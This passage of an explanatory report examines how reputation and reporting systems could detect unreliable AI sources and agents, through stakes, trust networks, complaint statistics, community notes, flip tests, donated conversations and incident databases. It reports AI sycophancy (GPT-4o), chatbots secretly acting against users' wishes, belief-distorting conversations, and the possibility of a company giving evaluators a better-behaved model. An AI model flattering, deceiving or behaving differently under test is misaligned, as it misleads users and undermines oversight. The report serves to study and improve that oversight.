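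One remedy is to make operators put up a stake, money that they lose if they cheat. In the large-job example, a $100 stake would cut the value of stealing to $550. Tying up that money, at a cost of 3% per period, would also cut the value of honest work from $600 to $570, but this is still more than the value of stealing. Gatta and colleagues found that larger stakes generally discourage theft but also give honest operators less reason to spend money on quality.

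Their computer solutions also showed that theft usually pays in fewer situations when a cheat has to start from nothing than when part of the old record survives. These results are all theoretical, since the model assumes feedback is predictable and they did not test it on data from a real market.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework, that a client can check a mathematical proof automatically, whereas open-ended research requires either a trusted worker or expensive supervision. Clients therefore most need a reputation record for work they can't easily check, but their ratings of that work are the least reliable.

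*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each kind of work and giving more weight to thoroughly checked results. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Another has done only 50 debugging tasks but also 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. For a security audit of software that handles $10 million, a single overall score would probably rank the first agent higher, while separate records would rank the second higher.

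Chishti and colleagues have not tested their design. Dividing an agent's history by subject makes each part more relevant but leaves less evidence in it. In the example, the second agent has only 30 audits, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 98%.

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each score to a payment or a verified task, using the median instead of the average, and limiting how much any one reviewer or funder can contribute. They did not build or test this combination. The company Helixa already ignores the raw averages and calculates its own scores for agents on Base, but those scores help only the people who use Helixa.

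Zhang and colleagues built and tested a prototype called AgentValve. Each account extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to specific other accounts. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller, directly or through intermediaries. Good feedback frees that trust for another payment, and bad feedback uses it up.

Suppose honest users have extended a total of $20 of trust to a fraudster. Even if the fraudster creates 10,000 agents that all praise each other, honest users can't have more than $20 at risk with all of them combined at any one time. In the tests, this limit held with up to 10,000 fake identities, whereas under two simpler scoring rules the amount at risk grew along with the number of fakes.

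The protection also restricted ordinary trade. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links from real Ethereum transactions. Of 100 sample payments, 44 were impossible because too little trust connected the two sides, and even generous settings allowed only 50. Nearly all payments went through on denser artificial networks, so the problem might ease as a market grows. The system also depends on a founding group of accounts that everyone has to trust from the start, which makes it less decentralized than it appears.

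AgentValve limits how much money is at risk at one time but not how much buyers lose over the years. If a buyer doesn't report a problem before the deadline, the system treats the result as neutral and makes the trust available again. An agent that sold convincing but false information could therefore keep deceiving buyers as long as they didn't notice.

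## Which designs could catch bad AI sources sooner?

People can report only the failures they notice, and a reputation system needs enough reports to distinguish an unreliable source from an unlucky one. Several proposed designs would collect more reports, make better use of a small number, or find faults that no user has reported.

### How many reports does it take?

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a week and a fault spoils 1 in 1,000 of them. If 1% of the people who get one of those 10,000 bad answers report it, the fault adds about 100 reports a week. People also complain about answers that were fine. If they do so once per 100,000 answers, the usual total is 100 complaints a week, and chance alone would rarely move it by more than 20, so a jump to 200 would be obvious.

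A fault that affects few people, or that few people notice, barely changes the total.

| Fault | Bad answers | Reports of the fault | All complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 answers to anyone | 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| Every answer to a group that gets 1 in 10,000 answers | 1,000 | 10 | 110 |
| 1 in 10 answers to the same small group | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 in 1,000 answers to anyone, but only 0.01% of those affected report it | 10,000 | 1 | 101 |

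The small group might be patients who ask about warfarin. Even if all of them got bad advice, the total would stay within its normal range.

Sorting complaints by subject would help. The group's 1,000 weekly answers would normally produce one mistaken complaint about every two years, so ten complaints in a week would stand out. A single complaint wouldn't stand out, because if the chatbot's users formed 10,000 groups of that size, about 100 would produce a mistaken complaint in any given week.

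Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test that compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. It repeats the comparison as each report arrives, while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit. If the group's share of reports is β times its share of users, and it files at most b times as many reports per actual harm as users in general, then:

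group's rate of harm / average rate of harm ≥ β / b

For example, people over 70 might make up 4% of users but 7% of reports, so β is 1.75. If b is at most 1.25, people over 70 suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user. When applied to vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the test needed only a fraction of the original data to identify groups already known to fare worse. With a chatbot, usually only the company knows each group's share of users, and people would have to reveal which groups they belong to.

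The 1% reporting rate is a guess. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that users of a chatbot for software developers rated only about 0.6% of its answers, counting both praise and complaints.

Manipulated users may report even less. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In a separate sample of rated conversations, users gave above-average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower where users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, and many of those users expressed regret. People seem to complain about results they regret but not about false beliefs they still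 hold.

### Notes across the whole web

Forethought suggests extending community notes to any web page. AI would write the notes, and the reader's browser would display them beside doubtful claims. Another AI system would predict whether a large majority of readers would find a note helpful, so the note could appear before readers had rated it. Their later reactions would show whether the prediction was right.

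Forethought estimates that checking a tweet-length post costs 1 to 10 cents. For a post with 10,000 readers, that is at most a thousandth of a cent per reader. A chatbot's answer has only one reader, and checking all 10 million answers in the example would cost $100,000 to $1 million a week. Checking a random 1% of them would cost $1,000 to $10,000. If the checker recognised every mistake, it would find about 100 bad answers, as many as the users reported. But only the company could draw that sample, because nobody else sees all the answers.

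The proposal would mainly improve timing and, if browsers included it, reach. X's AI note writers have already written notes that people approve of. Young's early version searched the web with Perplexity, then used Claude to draft a note and check that the linked page supported it. But Young found that after seeing only a few search results, it tended to deny that events had happened, which is dangerous with breaking news.

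Forethought expects adoption and trust to be harder than the technology. Few browser extensions apart from ad blockers reach a large audience. The notes would probably need the cooperation of a browser maker or platform, but Google, which makes the most popular browser, also makes a chatbot.

Predicted approval is also a weaker safeguard than real approval. A model trained on past ratings would probably repeat the raters' blind spots, and its predictions would replace their judgement in the first hours.

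### Track records and tests

Forethought also proposes a browser tool that shows how reliable a public figure or organisation has been. AI would collect past statements and check whether factual claims matched primary sources, predictions came true and promises were kept. Assessing one record might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, but many readers could share the result. The record would include accurate statements, so it could give an error rate, unlike a count of Community Notes. The tool could also count deletions, so a source couldn't improve its record by removing its mistakes.

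Such a tool would provide attribution and combination, and a source with a bad record would lose some trust if people looked at the record. Unreliable sources would therefore have a reason to discredit the tool, sue its makers or set up a rival. Forethought proposes publishing the method in response. On disputed subjects, it suggests letting readers choose which sources to trust, but then two political camps could see different records for the same person.

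Forethought proposes public tests of AI systems' "epistemic virtue", which covers qualities such as calibration, clarity and freedom from bias, flattery and manipulation. One kind, a flip test, could catch the chatbot that favours its advertisers. A tester describes two equally good hotels, names one as the advertiser's, then swaps the names and asks again. An unbiased chatbot would recommend the advertiser's hotel about half the time. If it did so in 60% of 1,000 trials, the result would be more than six standard errors from an even split, revealing a bias that no single user could see.

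A test of calibration needs a scoring rule that doesn't reward exaggerated confidence. One such rule penalizes each answer by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time averages a penalty of 0.21 if it states 70% confidence, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

Researchers have built some tests of this kind. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses questions from people who let researchers collect their conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT, and many of these people mentioned loneliness or distress. It keeps the longer conversations secret so developers can't easily train their models to pass. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) has people discuss health, finance or policy with a chatbot. Testing with people costs more than giving a model a fixed list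 of questions, so it is harder to repeat for every update.

Developers may still learn to score well on tests without improving their AIs, and Forethought suggests varying the test methods to make this harder. A company could also give testers a better-behaved version of its AI than its customers get. Forethought doesn't expect most people to look up the test results, so the results would have to reach the public through journalists and other experts.

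### Making private answers visible

Testers can ask a chatbot the same questions other people ask, though they can't see the answers those people get. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots, tested on 10 false claims in January 2026, repeated them more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports a rate of 35% for 10 products in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The claims come from current news, so the rate may change partly because the claims are easier or harder.

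NewsGuard describes the audit as quarterly and ran another round in May 2026. GPT-4o's sycophantic update lasted less than a week, so a similar fault could begin and end between rounds.

Users can also publish their own conversations. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs collected 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X over about six months. They searched these for AI systems that seemed to act against their users' wishes, especially in secret, and found 698 separate incidents.

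Some people posted screenshots, while others posted a public link to the conversation on the chatbot's own site. A link is stronger evidence because the user can't alter the text, and it usually shows more of what the user typed to get the answer. Automated searches of such posts could flag a problem within minutes, but they find only what somebody chose to post.

Users' posts can reveal a problem even when they aren't complaints. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tracked the subjects of 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support or becoming attached to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. The paper's monitoring method could have detected the rise by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue.

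The method was developed with hindsight, and a rise in discussion of a subject doesn't prove harm. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male than the general population.

Researchers can find faults in donated conversations even if no user noticed them or posted about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a collection of 138,231 ChatGPT conversations from 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. A fault in 1 in 1,000 conversations would appear about 138 times in that collection. A company also can't treat donors better than other users if it doesn't know who will donate.

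But the conversations span more than three years and average about 860 a week, so a fault that lasted one week would appear about once. At the same rate of use, about 7,000 people would have to donate conversations continuously to provide 20 examples in that week.

Other researchers have asked for conversations from people who say a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) obtained usable logs from 19 people, some through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The organisation's survey supplied the 185 reports in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026). These collections show how conversations go wrong, but not how often, because they leave out everyone who was unharmed or never realised what had happened.

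Privacy is the main obstacle to donation. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that long histories may identify a person even after researchers remove names. A patient's age, town, job and prescriptions could be enough. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study of conversations donated by people who reported harm, therefore released only yes-or-no labels for each message. Outsiders can rerun the statistics but can't check whether the labels are right, whereas anyone can read a note on X and the post it corrects.

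Some people will accept the risk for money. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories from volunteers paid by a data company. But people with the most sensitive conversations may be the least willing to sell them.

### Public reports of incidents and flaws

The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, is a lasting public record of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. It held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Most of its cases come from the news, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that a case can take days, weeks or months to enter such a database.

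News coverage also favours dramatic events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that subtle persuasion and growing dependence rarely produce a single event to report. A long list of incidents also doesn't prove that anyone bore a cost. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American investors. When a company had not disclosed the relevant risk, the comparison could not show whether the incident had cost it nothing or the cost had gone unreported.

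*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains why raw incident counts mislead. A count rises when AI becomes more harmful, but also when more people use it or journalists cover it more. If harmful incidents double while use triples, the rate of harm per use falls by a third.

In one example, researchers searched the database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries described whole classes of users. Three other 2025 entries were safety tests. Under their framework, the researchers estimate harm and use separately, and draw no conclusion when the evidence is too weak.

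People can report a flaw before it hurts anyone. In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for outsiders to disclose flaws, with a standard worksheet for describing them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems in a 2026 follow-up, *FLARE-AI*. Many researchers they spoke to didn't know where to send a report. Only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

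Most forms also identified the system only by the model's name. Developers told the researchers that they needed to know the version, the location, and whether the person had used the website, the programming interface or another company's product. Without those details, nobody can trace a failure to the system that caused it.

FLARE-AI is a single form with six required fields, and it can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. This would improve attribution and help reports reach the people who can fix a fault. But it keeps no central store of reports, so it wouldn't by itself produce a public tally. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

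In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that reports are most useful when combined. They propose a mechanism that collects reports about one AI system from anyone the system affects, checks them for patterns over time, and commits an administrator to act on any pattern that appears.

Dai, Raji and colleagues contrast two American government databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply, but the researchers know of no enforcement action or law that came from analysing the complaints together. Officials who run VAERS, the vaccine database, look for side effects that people report unusually often. After doctors noticed heart inflammation in some people vaccinated against COVID-19, analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the risk was concentrated in younger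 men.

Without such a system, the public depends on faults going viral. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o so quickly partly because its flattery was funny and easy to share. A wrong answer about a blood thinner is less likely to spread that way.

A developer that runs a reporting system for its own model can fix a fault at once but may ignore or hide the reports. An outside group can publish them but can't change the model, and it may run out of money. Mozilla collected evidence from YouTube users about recommendations they regretted, but YouTube never said whether the findings had led to a change. UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists. Critics or competitors could also flood a system with false reports, although an administrator could check reports by asking for the conversation or repeating the question.

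### One account per person

If anyone can file reports or ratings, an attacker with AI can file thousands. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed privacy-preserving tools that show which online accounts belong to real people.

In one version of the idea, an issuer such as a government office checks that someone is a real person, and the person's phone then proves this to websites. As with Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, each person gets one pseudonym per site and doesn't have to reveal a name.

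Credentials would help with combination, because an attacker would need a real person for every vote. If people rented out their credentials for $50, 1,000 votes would cost $50,000, ten times as much as with the $5 AI accounts in the earlier example. But $500 would still buy ten votes, enough to supply half the ratings on a typical Greek note. A credential also doesn't show that its holder is impartial, has read the post, or isn't copying a chatbot's opinion.

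The loss of privacy begins at enrolment, when people may have to show an issuer their identity documents, face or iris. Some people have no identity documents, and dissidents may not trust an issuer their government controls.

A permanent pseudonym creates another danger on a platform that publishes its ratings, as X does. If someone worked out which pseudonym belonged to a nurse, they could read every rating the nurse had given, and the nurse couldn't switch to a new pseudonym. Encryption wouldn't stop people from guessing who was behind a pseudonym from what that person rated and when.

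### Crowds raise the alarm, professionals investigate

People can report an illness to VAERS without deciding whether a vaccine caused it, and specialists then investigate. A similar hybrid for AI would need users to notice that something had gone wrong, but not to know why.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, an association of more than 60 fact-checking organisations, wants Meta to combine volunteers with professionals. In its response to the Oversight Board's opinion, EFCSN (2026) says that 900 notes became visible in the first six months of Meta's American programme, while Meta used professionals' work to label about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU over a similar period. It also cites Meta's figure that 95% of users don't click through to a post behind a fact-checker's warning label.

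These figures overstate the difference in the amount of checking, because Meta can apply one fact-check to many copies of a claim. The 900 notes also date from the programme's start, and the total has since grown many times over. The network's members also have an interest in the outcome, since they stand to lose work if Meta ends its fact-checking programme in Europe. But applying one verdict many times is a real advantage, and it would matter for AI, where a model may give thousands of people the same wrong answer.

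Governments could require companies to take part. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls a reporting system for harmful events a critical first step toward judging the costs and benefits of regulation. The system's designers would have to specify which events count, what a report must contain, who must or may report, and who sees the results.

Existing laws cover little of this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but its definition leaves out many harms most people would call serious, and nobody has to publish the reports. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, apply to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. A chatbot's wrong answer about ibuprofen probably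 wouldn't qualify under either.

There are good reasons not to give officials the last word on what is true. Even professional fact-checkers often disagree, so an official verdict may depend on who gives it. Many Twitter users distrusted companies in this role. A government agency could be worse, because an agency that could order corrections to a chatbot's answers could also order changes to answers about the government's own record.

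These objections apply much less to investigating a fault than to ruling on a political dispute. A regulator could be allowed to demand records and make a company answer reports, but not to decide which opinions a chatbot may express. If the original reports stayed public, outsiders could see which ones the regulator had ignored. Investigators could also publish their test questions so that anyone could repeat the tests.

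Suppose ten people report in one week that a chatbot gave them bad advice about warfarin. A pharmacist could ask the chatbot 200 versions of the question and mark the answers. If 60 were wrong, the company would have reproducible evidence, and patients could get a warning about that version of the model. The ten people wouldn't need to agree politically or know anything about drug interactions.

Investigators would still have to decide how many reports justify a closer look. In the earlier example, following up every group with a single complaint would produce about 100 false alarms a week for one chatbot. Waiting for three complaints within three weeks would remove nearly all of those, but the fault affecting one in ten warfarin answers would typically go unnoticed for about three weeks. Software could shorten the wait by asking the chatbot each reported question again, several times and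 in different words, and passing on only the faults that recurred.
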